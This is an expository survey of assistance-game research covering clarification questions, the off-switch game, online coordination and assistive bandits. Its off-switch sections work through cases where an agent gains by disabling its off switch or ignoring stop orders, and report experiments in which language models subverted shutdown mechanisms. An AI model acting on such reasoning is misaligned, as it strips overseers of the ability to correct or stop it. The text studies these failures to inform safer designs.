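People often give language models ambiguous requests. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, treat the resulting conversation as a conversational assistance game. The state consists of the outside world and the conversation so far, and θ is the user's intent, written in ordinary language. The user makes a request, and the two players then take turns. The agent can ask a question or act, for example by answering the request. At the end, both players receive a reward for how well the result fits the intent, minus a penalty for the messages the user had to read and write. In one version of the game, the agent's answer ends the conversation, while in the other the user can reject and correct it.

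Exact planning is out of reach in this game, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an approximate method called REVOIR. In their question-answering tests, it decides whether to ask as follows:

1. A language model proposes five possible intents and rates how well each fits the conversation. The ratings, rescaled to add up to 1, are the agent's belief.
2. The model drafts five questions. For each one, it simulates how a user with each intent would reply, updates the belief and drafts the answer it would then give.
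3. It scores these answers against the possible intents, averages the scores and subtracts the cost of the messages. The question with the highest result sets the value of asking.
4. It estimates the value of acting now in a similar way, and asks only if asking is worth more.

If the user can correct a wrong answer, acting provides information too. Suppose the agent has one dinner to make and is 70 percent sure the user wants soup. The user can send back a wrong dish and get the right one, but the effort takes away c points. Acting then earns 1 − 0.3c points on average, while asking earns 0.5. Acting is better even if a correction takes away 1.5 points, three times as much as the question. But if a wrong dish lost a point and the user couldn't correct it, acting would earn 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, and the agent should ask.

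Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on a set of ambiguous factual questions. They compared it with several baselines, including ReAct, a common method in which a model reasons in text before deciding what to do. Two other baselines focused on uncertainty. One asked until its belief was concentrated enough. The other, REIGN, worked like REVOIR but valued a question by how much it reduced uncertainty about the intent, not by how much it improved the answer. These are the results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when the agent's answer ended the conversation:

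| Method | Questions per conversation | Correctness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| Fine-tuned to ask questions (better of two versions) | 3.3 | 0.451 |
| Asks until its belief is concentrated | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| REIGN, most accurate setting | 5.3 | 0.540 |
| REVOIR, lowest word limits | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, most accurate setting | 5.6 | 0.553 |
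| ReAct with 20 samples per turn | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| ReAct, given the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

The differences in correctness are small. REVOIR's clearest advantage is that it asked half as many questions as ReAct and scored nearly the same. ReAct with 20 samples was more accurate than any version of REVOIR but used far more computation. With GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR was more accurate than every version of ReAct. The two methods that focused on uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

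When users could correct the agent, REVOIR on the small Llama model was the only method that needed fewer clarifications, counting both questions and corrections. REIGN's best accuracy score was slightly higher, at 0.58 against 0.57, but it needed 6.9 clarifications per conversation, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR.

More reasoning did not lead ReAct to ask more clarifying questions. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few at higher reasoning settings, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to compose its answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other reasoning models, but they tested mostly small ones, so the largest models may behave differently.

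In a second test, the agent prepared meals in a text simulation of a household for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 58.8 percent of the preferences when it had examples of the same users' preferences, and 56.0 percent when it had examples only from other users. A model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. An agent that always asked scored about 6 percentage points lower than REVOIR. Without examples, REVOIR did about as well as that agent while asking one eleventh as many questions.

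In the household test, REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, so it could not have made Alice's crust first and asked about the filling later. It also plans only one question ahead, so it may miss two questions that are useful only together. Because each game ends with the conversation, REVOIR's estimate of an answer's value leaves out any help with later requests, which accounted for most of the 0.3n points in the soup example.

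The users were simulated, and in the question-answering test GPT-4o-mini both played the user and graded the answers. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the grader about quality in 41 of 57. REVOIR predicted replies with a separate user model, so it did not have a perfect model of its partner. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call tests with real users an important next step.

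### Waiting for approval

The agent can say what it is about to do and give the human a chance to stop it, instead of asking what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent has a reason to do this. In the game, the agent can act immediately without consulting the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off for a payoff of zero. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

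Suppose the agent believes that an action is worth +10 points to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once earns 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. If the agent waits and the human never errs, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting earns 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points on average.

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad:

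value of waiting = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 if e is below 0.4. If the agent is 95 percent sure that the action is good, acting earns 9 points and waiting earns 9.5 − 10e, so waiting is better only if e is below 0.05.

| Agent's confidence | Acting at once | Waiting, if she never errs | Waiting wins if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
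| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

With these payoffs, an agent that leans toward acting should wait exactly when the human is less likely to be wrong than the agent is. The agent has more reason to wait when a bad action would lose more. If a bad action lost 100 points instead of 10, an agent that was 95 percent sure the action was good would expect to earn 4.5 points by acting and 9.5 − 14.5e by waiting, where e is the human's error rate. It should therefore wait even for a human who errs a third of the time.

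Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a human who never errs is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. Her decision gives the agent information without reducing its reward, and such information can't lower the expected reward of an agent that uses it well. But her decision has to depend on what the action is worth to her. If the switch went off at random, the agent would gain nothing by leaving the switch working.

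They also derive a formula for a human who can make mistakes. If the agent's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here E[π′] is the average rate at which she becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises, and P(correction) is the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. If the human never errs and the agent expects the action to be worth 2 points, the agent gains about 3.1 points by waiting when σ is 10. When σ is 1, it gains less than 0.01, which even a slight delay would outweigh.

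### Once the agent has learned enough

The original off-switch game has only one round. Suppose the same action comes up repeatedly and the human errs 10 percent of the time. The agent starts with a belief of 0.6 that the action is good, and the human approves it. Bayes' rule raises the belief to 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93, so the agent is now less likely to be wrong than the human is. If it considered only the next round, it would stop waiting after a single approval.

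An agent that expects at least three rounds does better by waiting a second time. It loses 0.31 points on average in round two but gains 0.47 in round three from what it learns. A longer relationship can therefore justify more waiting, just as it justifies more questions. But as approvals accumulate, the agent learns less from each new one and eventually stops waiting.

AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned everything it can from the human's decisions, it has no reason to defer to the human, even if it is still uncertain. If it remains 60 percent sure that the action is good and her decision can't change that, acting earns an average of 2 points, and letting her stop it can only lower that average.

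The agent may also have other ways to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves these out, and that an agent with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. With a belief of 0.6 and a human who errs 10 percent of the time, waiting earns 5 points. If the agent could learn what it needs alone, at a loss of 0.5 points, it would earn 5.5 by disabling the switch.

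A good assistant should sometimes overrule people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. If an agent is justified in being 95 percent confident, it does more good by overruling people who err more than 5 percent of the time. But people need an off switch most when the agent's confidence is not justified.

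*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which an agent loses its incentive to obey shutdown commands because of errors in the set of reward functions its programmers gave it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites this result as a reason why uncertainty about the reward does not guarantee that an agent will be corrigible, meaning that it will cooperate when its creators try to correct it or shut it down.

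Suppose an action is harmful, but a faulty prior makes the agent 99 percent sure that it is good. The human errs 5 percent of the time. When she orders the agent to stop, its confidence falls only to 84 percent, and it still expects to gain 6.8 points by ignoring her. If the prior probability of harm had been zero, no number of orders would change the agent's belief. A wrong model of the human can have a similar effect. In the block task from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, nothing the human did could get a literal agent with a low prior to build the wide shape.

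### Adding doubt or requiring obedience

Designers could make the agent less confident than its evidence warrants, but then it would also defer when it shouldn't. Suppose an agent is right 95 percent of the time, but its designers set its confidence at 60 percent. It will wait for a human who errs 20 percent of the time and earn 7.5 points on average, instead of the 9 it would earn by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the loss grows when the agent has more actions to choose from. They advise designers to represent the agent's uncertainty accurately, because too much confidence makes it hard to correct and too little makes it ineffective. That advice doesn't help designers who don't know that their prior is wrong.

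Carey argues for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, obedience might depend on one small module that engineers have verified, rather than on a correct prior and a correct set of reward functions. Carey also finds problems with simple ways of doing this.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) defend part of the original argument in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They prove that an agent will stay under the supervision of a human who makes mistakes only if it represents its uncertainty about what she wants, though this alone is not sufficient. They also note that someone forced to choose between two options she can't compare may choose differently each time. The agent would take this for error and have less reason to defer to her. They therefore want agents to allow for the possibility that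 she has no preference between the two.

For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues propose that the agent rank its options first by whether they comply with a shutdown instruction, and consider the task only to break ties. No amount of task reward can then justify disobeying, however confident the agent is. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The experiments show that the problem occurs in practice, but they don't test the off-switch argument, because those models were not built as assistance-game agents.

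The ranking prevents an agent from reasoning its way out of a shutdown, at least if the agent recognizes the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would find this priority hard to learn from people's choices. The ranking also removes the agent's discretion when overruling the human would be right, so a car that followed the rule would have to stop if the toddler told it to.

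## Can both players learn to coordinate over many rounds?

In the examples so far, the agent had a model of the human, or the human knew how the agent would interpret her actions. Two players with neither kind of knowledge must work out a shared code while they play. At the ICML conference in July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues presented the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee for this problem.

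### Three dishes and two cards

Their online assistance game lasts T rounds, and each round has its own preference:

1. The human sees θₜ, her preference for this round, and chooses an action.
2. The agent sees her action but not θₜ, and chooses a response.
3. Both players receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, and both see it.

The human knows θₜ, so she can work out what any other pair of actions would have earned, while the agent learns only what its own response earned. Preferences can come in any order, but nothing that happens during play can change them.

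Suppose the human wants soup in 50 of 100 rounds, salad in 30 and stew in 20. She can hold up a red card or a blue card, and the cards have no value in themselves. The agent then makes one of the three dishes. Both players earn 1 point if it is the dish she wants and 0 otherwise.

Two cards can't distinguish three dishes, so the players do best to give up on stew. If red means soup and blue means salad, they earn 50 + 30 = 80 points. They would earn 70 with cards for soup and stew, and 50 with cards for salad and stew. An agent that ignored the cards and always made soup would also earn 50.

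The reverse code also earns 80, but players who follow different codes earn nothing.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret, the reward the pair missed compared with the best fixed joint policy chosen in hindsight:

R = α · max Σ r(π_H, π_A; θₜ) − Σ r(aₜ^H, aₜ^A; θₜ), with both sums over rounds t = 1 to T

The maximum is over all joint policies, where π_H gives a human action for each preference and π_A gives a response to each human action. The last sum is what the players actually earned. The target is a fraction α of the best total, where α is between 0 and 1.

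Suppose the players earn 60 points while they learn. When α = 1, the target is 80 points, so their regret is 80 − 60 = 20. When α = 1 − 1/e (about 0.632), the target is 50.6 points, so their regret is −9.4. A learning algorithm succeeds if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, because the average shortfall per round then goes to zero.

Players who change their policy partway through can sometimes outscore the best fixed policy. If all twenty stew rounds came at the end, players who gave one card a new meaning after round 80 could earn all 100 points.

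### How simple learners get stuck

The players could repeat whatever has worked before. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) analyzes two learners who do this. The sender has an urn for each state of the world, which starts with one ball for each signal. She draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends that signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each response, and he draws his response from the urn for the signal he received. Both players then return their balls, and if the response was right, each adds another ball of the same kind.

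The expected success of such a pair rises on average. With two states and two signals, the players always end up with a perfect code, but Hu and colleagues prove that with more states and signals they may settle on a flawed one. Suppose soup, salad and stew are equally likely and the human has a red, a blue and a green card. Red and blue may both come to mean soup, while green means either salad or stew. The agent then has to guess when it sees green, so the pair succeeds in only two thirds of the rounds.

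*Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication* (Bhatt and Buro, 2021) found the same problem in simulations with more sophisticated learners that shared a reward. Changing only the sender largely solved it. Much like a pedagogic human, the new sender calculates how strongly a receiver using Bayes' rule would believe in the true state after each possible message, and sends the message that makes this belief strongest. Nearly all pairs then reached the best joint policy, although the receiver still learned by trial and error.

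A pair can also settle on an equilibrium in which nobody communicates. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) tested four learning algorithms on games in which sender and receiver may have different rewards. The algorithms reliably reached strict equilibria, where either player would do worse by changing policy alone. In some of these, the sender gives the same signal whatever she knows, like the cook who fetches an onion for either dish.

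### Choosing what the signals should mean

In the card game, the human has 2³ = 8 possible policies and the agent has 3² = 9, which makes 72 joint policies. A computer can easily check them all and find the four that earn 80. In general, N preferences, M_H human actions and M_A responses allow

M_H^N · M_A^(M_H)

joint policies. With 30 dishes and 20 cards, that is about 4 × 10⁶⁸.

A planner can avoid searching over the human's policies by looking up her best reply to each agent policy, as in the planning method of Malik and colleagues. But the agent still has 30²⁰ policies, and checking a billion per second would take about 11 trillion years.

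Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead treat the agent's policy as a set of pairs, each with a human action and the agent's response. For a given preference, the set is worth as much as its best pair, because the human will choose the action in that pair. In the card game, the planner therefore has to pick responses that together suit her in as many rounds as possible.

This is easy when each response suits only one preference, since the planner can assign the cards to the most common ones. It becomes hard when responses overlap. Suppose the human wants one of four dishes, and the agent can do one kind of preparation per round:

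| Preparation | Dishes it suits, with the number of rounds | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Heat stock | Vegetable soup (26), chicken soup (24) | 50 |
| Wash lettuce | Vegetable salad (26), chicken salad (24) | 50 |
| Chop vegetables | Vegetable soup (26), vegetable salad (26) | 52 |

With two cards, the best choice is stock and lettuce, which together suit all 100 rounds. A planner that starts with the most useful single preparation picks chopped vegetables. Adding stock or lettuce then covers only 24 more rounds, for a total of 76.

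Computer scientists call this the maximum coverage problem. Given a collection of sets, the task is to choose k of them that cover as many elements as possible. Here the elements are preferences, the sets are responses, and k is the number of cards.

Heating stock is worth 50 rounds on its own but only 24 once the agent also chops vegetables. A function with such diminishing returns is called submodular, meaning that an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. This property limits how badly a planner can do by picking one response at a time. The key step appears in a proof in *Differentially Private Online Submodular Maximization* (2020). Adding all k responses from the best set to the current set would close the gap to the best total. Because returns diminish, at least one of those responses must close at least 1/k of the gap by itself.

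A planner that always adds the most useful response therefore has at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the gap left after k picks. With two cards, that is one quarter, so the planner is guaranteed at least 75 percent of the best total. With ten cards, the guarantee is about 65 percent, and it falls toward 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, as the number of cards grows.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a different method, taken from *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization* (2023), that gives the same fraction even when the human's actions affect the reward directly. The planner starts with mixed plans, in which a card might stand half for stock and half for chopped vegetables. Standard algorithms can improve such plans gradually. The planner then picks one definite response for each card at random, with the odds set by the mixture.

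The planner can lose reward in this last step. Suppose the mixed plan gives each of two cards a weight of 1/2 on a response that suits the human. These weights add up to 1, so she counts as fully served. But if the planner picks a response for each card independently, using the weights as probabilities, there is a 1/4 chance that neither card gets a suitable one. With k cards that each have weight 1/k on a suitable response, the chance is (1 − 1/k)^k, which never exceeds 1/e.

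No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for problems that most computer scientists believe have none. "Efficient" means that the computing time grows only polynomially with the numbers of preferences and actions. The proof relies on Uriel Feige's 1998 result that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections of sets in which some k sets cover everything from those in which no k sets cover much more than 63 percent. An algorithm that guaranteed more than 63 percent in assistance games could make this distinction. A researcher would run it on preferences drawn at random from the collection and check whether any of its policies did well enough.

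This limit is about computation, so it would apply even if one planner controlled both players. It also concerns the hardest cases with many cards, since with only two a computer can check every pair of responses. Soma (2018), in *No-regret algorithms for online k-submodular maximization*, explains that measuring regret against a fraction of the best total is reasonable when even the one-off version of a problem is NP-hard.

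The guarantee can still be weak. In the card game, 63 percent of the best total is 50.6 points, barely more than the 50 points an agent earns by always making soup. Players who reached this target might have learned almost nothing about each other.

### A stable human and an adaptive agent

The agent can't run the planner because it never sees θₜ, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the human run it. The planner chooses for both players, like the imaginary coordinator used to find the best pair of policies, but it bases its choice on the preferences from earlier rounds. The human follows her half of the planned pair. The agent doesn't know its half, so it has to learn by trial and error how to respond to each of her actions.

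The total regret is the sum of two losses:

- **Planning loss:** the target minus what the planned pairs would have earned.
- **Coordination loss:** what the planned pairs would have earned minus what the players did earn.

The coordination loss depends on how often the plan changes. If red changes from meaning soup to meaning stew, the agent will keep making soup until it has scored zero enough times to try something else. If its partner changed the meaning every few rounds, the agent would never catch up.

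The human's algorithm therefore rarely changes policy. It improves its mixed plans with a method that usually keeps the current plan for the next round. It draws the random numbers that turn mixtures into definite responses only once, at the start of the game, so the policy stays the same whenever the mixture does. Over T rounds, the number of policy changes grows roughly as √T.

The agent needs to adapt quickly when a change comes. It runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action, so an unexpected result after a red card doesn't affect what it has learned about blue. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure the agent's success by its tracking regret, which compares its performance with that of a sequence of policies that may change p times. Standard algorithms keep this regret to around √(Tp), and they require only the available responses and the reward each attempt earned.

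If the human changes policy about √T times in T rounds, the agent's loss is around √(T · √T) = T^(3/4). Over 10,000 rounds, the human changes policy about 100 times and the agent loses about 1,000 points, or 0.1 per round. Halving that average takes 16 times as many rounds. Over 160,000 rounds, the human changes policy about 400 times and the agent loses about 8,000 points, or 0.05 per round. These figures leave out constants, logarithms and the numbers of actions, so they illustrate how the loss grows rather than predict scores.

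This approach may be able to achieve a lower exponent than 3/4. The planning method allows any limit S on the expected number of changes, with a planning loss of roughly √T + T/S. A limit of about T^(1/3) would bring both losses to around T^(2/3), and halving the average loss per round would then take eight times as many rounds.

When the players share a reward, the best joint policy is also the one a human would choose if she committed first and the agent always gave its best response. Some evidence suggests that people can lead this way when the agent adapts quickly. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports an experiment in which twenty people used a mouse or touchscreen to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height also depended on the hidden action of a machine, which was adjusting to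 reduce its own cost function. When the machine adjusted slowest, people's actions ended up near the equilibrium for simultaneous play, but when it adjusted fastest, they ended up near the outcome with the human as leader, which was better for the human.

In that game, neither player had a private preference to communicate, and the two had different goals. So the experiment supports the general idea that the speed of adaptation matters, but it doesn't test these algorithms. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove theorems and report no experiments with people or simulated players.

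### Agreeing on a code beforehand

The agent could avoid relearning if the human told it about each change. In a second pair of algorithms, the players agree before round one on a code that matches strings of human actions to agent policies. When the plan changes, the human temporarily stops signaling her preferences and plays a fixed string that marks the start of an announcement, followed by the string for the new policy. The agent watches for the start string, decodes the string after it and follows the new policy until the next announcement.

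The start string must be one that the human is unlikely to produce by accident. The players draw it at random and make it 2 log T actions long, with the logarithm to base M_H. In a card game of a million rounds, the string is 40 cards long, and the chance that the human plays it by accident at any point in the game is less than one in a million. Another four cards are enough to identify one of the agent's nine policies. An announcement therefore takes 44 rounds, during which the players may earn nothing.

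Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total loss now grows in proportion to the number of changes, or about √T. To halve their average shortfall, the players need four times as many rounds instead of 16 times as many, and to divide it by ten, they need 100 times as many instead of 10,000.

No algorithm can guarantee that the loss over T rounds grows more slowly than √T. Even if the human has only one possible action and wants one of two dishes each round, the agent must learn which dish she wants more often. When she wants both almost equally often, the agent can lose around √T points before it can tell.

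The guarantee still takes a very long time to become useful. The proof limits the expected number of policy changes to √(M_H · M_A · T) · ln T. In a million rounds of the card game, that allows about 34,000 changes, and announcing them all would take 1.5 million rounds. A person who made 100 requests a day would need 27 years to reach a million rounds. At 100 million rounds, announcements could still take up about a quarter of the game. The planner may well change policies less often than the limit allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

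### What the players have to know and do

The human's algorithm is too demanding for a person to follow in her head. She would have to remember every past preference, work out what each pair of actions would have earned, and sample from a complicated probability distribution. A computer could do this for her, but she would have to describe her preferences to it in a form it could use. She could then give the agent the same description and would no longer need to signal her preferences.

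Her algorithm also ignores the agent's behavior. If the agent has come to treat red as soup, the plan may still use red for salad, and she will follow it. A real person would probably notice what the agent does and adjust, but the theorem doesn't cover this. Adjusting might help the pair coordinate, or it might keep both players changing in response to each other without settling.

The agent needs to see its reward after every round, unlike in the original assistance game. Without rewards, the agent in the card game could learn only from the frequency of each card. If people supplied the rewards as ratings, the agent would depend on them to rate every response consistently.

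The planner needs the value of every possible pair of actions, not just a rating. *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) relaxes this requirement in a related problem, where a single decision-maker chooses up to k items per round and sees only the reward for that choice. An efficient algorithm keeps regret to around √T over T rounds, measured against 63 percent of the best total reward. A planner controlling both players in the card game faces this kind of problem, because the reward depends only on the set of dishes, not on which card stands for which dish. The result doesn't extend to two separate learners or to human actions that directly affect the reward.

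### Preferences that react to play

The algorithms also require preferences that don't depend on what happens in the game. To show why, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues imagine an opponent who picks each round's preference after seeing the history of play. The opponent also knows how likely each player is to choose each policy, but not which one they will choose.

In the game with three dishes and two cards, whatever the players do, there is at least one dish that the agent makes with a probability of no more than one half when the human wants it. If the agent makes soup and salad more reliably than that, it must usually make soup after one card and salad after the other. The human has no third card, so the agent makes stew less than half the time, whichever card she shows.

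If the opponent always picks such a dish, the players earn at most half a point per round on average. But at least one of the three dishes comes up in no more than a third of the rounds, so a fixed code for the other two would have earned at least two thirds of a point per round. Over T rounds, the players therefore fall at least T/6 points short of that code, and their average shortfall never goes to zero.

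This calculation uses the full best total as the target. If the target were 63 percent of that total, the players could still reach it in the three-dish game, because 63 percent of two thirds is 0.42, less than the half point they might earn. With five dishes and four cards, the same argument puts the best total at 0.8 points or more per round. The 63 percent target is then at least 0.506, slightly more than the half point they might earn.

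The opponent wins because the two players randomize separately. If they could toss a shared coin that the opponent couldn't see, they could leave out each dish a third of the time, and every dish would get through with a probability of two thirds.

The result means that no learning algorithm can cope with every possible way that preferences might react to play. Players may still be able to coordinate in some of these cases, since people rarely choose their dinner in order to make a kitchen robot fail. But the positive guarantee doesn't cover even much milder cases, such as a person who wants salad today because the agent made soup yesterday, or one who is still finding out what she likes.

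Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether players can reach the √T rate without agreeing on a code beforehand, and how much the regret has to grow with the number of actions. They also want to extend the game to long interactions with one fixed preference, such as a dinner with many steps, and to agents with private information, such as when only the robot knows what is left in the fridge.

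## What if the human is learning or changing too?

An assistance game assumes that the human knows θ from the start and that θ never changes. A real cook may not yet know whether she likes fennel soup. She may want dinner by seven but not realize that the agent can't lift a full pot. She may be getting better at chopping, or she may come to like saltier food because the agent keeps adding salt. An agent can help with missing knowledge or skill by giving her the right experience. If its actions also change what she wants, it is less clear what counts as helping.

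### When she doesn't know what she likes

Researchers usually model learning by trial and error as a multi-armed bandit. A player faces several slot machines, or arms, with unknown average rewards, and tries to find the best one without losing too much on the others. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, divide this job between two players. In each round:

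1. The human asks for an arm, based on the arms and rewards she has seen so far.
2. The agent sees her request and pulls either that arm or a different one.
3. The human sees which arm the agent pulled and what reward it gave. The agent doesn't see the reward.

In the kitchen, suppose the arms are two soups, and the worse one is worth 0.2 points less on average. If the human already knew which she preferred and asked for it 80 percent of the time, the agent could serve whichever soup she had requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove a bound that would limit the agent's total loss to 0.2 / (√0.8 − √0.2)² = 1 point, however long the game lasted.

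The same agent can fail with someone who is still learning. Say she knows she enjoys tomato soup 60 percent of the time. She would enjoy fennel soup 80 percent of the time, but she has never tried it. She tries it on the first evening, and there is a 20 percent chance that she doesn't enjoy it. If she doesn't, she asks for tomato from then on, because it has the better record. The agent soon serves only tomato, and the pair loses an average of 0.2 points per evening forever. That first bowl affects all her later requests, whereas someone who knows her tastes but makes random mistakes will ask for the right soup most of the time in the long run.

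The agent can prevent this by making her try each soup again, less and less often but without ever stopping. On all other evenings it serves the soup she has requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss per round then goes to zero, if she requests the soup with the best record more often than any other. The repeated tastings make her records more accurate, so the better soup eventually becomes her most frequent request, though the guarantee doesn't limit how long this takes.

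A person who chooses better alone is not necessarily easier to assist. Suppose someone choosing between two soups each evening asks for the same one again if she enjoyed it and switches if she didn't, a strategy called win-stay-lose-shift. Alone, she would eat the worse soup on a third of evenings, no matter how long she continued. But an agent that knows her strategy can work out every reward from her requests. It can then use the best strategy for an ordinary bandit problem, ignoring her requests when necessary. If each reward is either 0 or 1, the pair can do as well as the best possible single player.

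Chan and colleagues also give a minimum for how much the human must communicate. When each of N arms is equally likely to be the best, her requests must carry at least (1 − f) · log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which arm is best for the agent to choose wrongly with probability at most f. With 16 arms and an error rate of 10 percent, that is 2.6 bits.

They tested these ideas on simulated humans, using four arms and 50 rounds. They trained a neural network to assist each type of learner, and another to assist a human who already knows the best arm but sometimes errs. The table shows how much assistance changed the total reward:

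| How the human chooses | Agent has the right model | Agent assumes she knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Usually the best arm so far, otherwise at random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Favors arms that might turn out to be good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Picks each arm with the probability that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the right agent, the win-stay-lose-shift human scored only 3.5 points below what always pulling the best arm would have earned. The near-optimal learner fell 3.2 points short without any help. Assistance made that learner slightly worse because the agent was only approximately trained. A perfect agent could have avoided this by copying her requests. When the agent assumed that the human already knew her tastes, it did harm in four of the five cases.

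Win-stay-lose-shift has this advantage only when the agent can read a request without carrying it out. Chan and colleagues also tried a version in which the agent had to choose between pulling an arm and letting the human pull one. Agents trained on this version first tried out the arms for her, then watched what she chose, and finally took over. None of these tests involved people, and nobody knows which of the strategies, if any, describes real learners well.

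*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies only the problem of inferring the agent's preferences without its help. Its example is a recommender system for someone who tries a range of film genres before discovering that she likes thrillers.

Asking a person questions may not help if she hasn't yet formed the preference she is asked about. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) presents a shopping benchmark in which simulated users sometimes need an example or an explanation before they can say which features they want. None of the five frontier language models tested got above 56 percent accuracy after five turns of conversation. The models could find suitable products, but they taught the users too little about what to look for.

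### When she knows her aim but not how to reach it

Sometimes the agent knows something that the human needs to know. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath et al., 2017) studies a human and a robot arm that clear a table together over several rounds. Both want to get as many objects as possible into the bins. The robot knows the reward for every pair of actions, but the human doesn't know that the robot may knock her bin of cups off the table, or that it can't lift the farther of two bottles when that bottle is full of water.

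Part of their reward table makes a two-by-two game:

| | She only clears the cups | She also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches for the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 |
| Agent reaches for both bottles | 0 | 4 |

The agent moves first. At the start, the human only clears the cups, because she sees no reason to do anything else. After each round, she has a 90 percent chance of learning the best response to what the agent has just done. She learns nothing about its other action. Over three rounds, the agent's plans earn these averages:

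| Agent's plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bottles every time | 0 | 3.60 | 3.96 | 7.56 |
| Nearer bottle every time | 1 | 2.80 | 2.98 | 6.78 |
| Nearer bottle once, then both | 1 | 0 | 3.60 | 4.60 |

The agent's best plan is to reach for both bottles at once and fail. It gives up a point in round one, but the human sees the problem and can fix it in the next round. With only two rounds, this plan would earn 3.6 points and reaching for the nearer bottle would earn 3.8, so the demonstration wouldn't be worth it.

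Seeing the bin fall doesn't show her that the other bottle is too heavy. An agent that wrongly believes she learns the whole table from one failure would choose the plan in the last row, because it expects that plan to earn a safe point first and 8.56 points in total.

Nikolaidis and colleagues prove that the best policy is quick to compute if the agent can observe whether the human has learned. Once she has learned the action that the agent chose to reveal, the agent should keep using it. Any better action worth revealing later would have been even more worth revealing earlier, when more rounds remained to benefit from it. If the agent has to infer from her behavior whether she has learned, the running time of their general method grows exponentially with the number of agent actions.

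Sixty people each did the task for three rounds in a test of the two assumptions about learning. Agents that modeled people as learning only about the action they had seen earned 42 percent more than agents that modeled them as learning everything at once. The advantage was 52 percent when the experimenter asked people after each round what they had learned and gave the agent their answers. The main effect was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

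The reason was largely the one in the example. In the version without questions, six of the ten people who had seen only the first kind of failure didn't empty the bottle in round two. People also learned more slowly than was assumed in the model. After seeing the agent fail with both bottles, 73 percent gave the best response in the next round, instead of the expected 90 percent, though everyone had learned it by round three.

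The experiment used one task, with participants from a university campus, and the experimenter explained the failure in terms of torque. In simulations of other tasks, the better model kept its advantage across a wide range of game lengths, but this advantage shrank in very long games because people eventually learned everything.

The human in this model doesn't ask why the agent fails. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) studies an algorithm that chooses what information to show a learning decision-maker. It also leaves out this kind of reasoning, though it notes that a person who knew the algorithm was choosing strategically might respond strategically too.

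### When her skill grows

An agent that does most of the work can earn a high reward but leave the human unable to do the task alone. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) therefore give the two players different rewards in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*. The learner is rewarded for how well the task goes with the agent's help. The agent, as the coach, earns what they call the value of independence, which is the reward the learner could expect if the agent stopped helping from that moment on.

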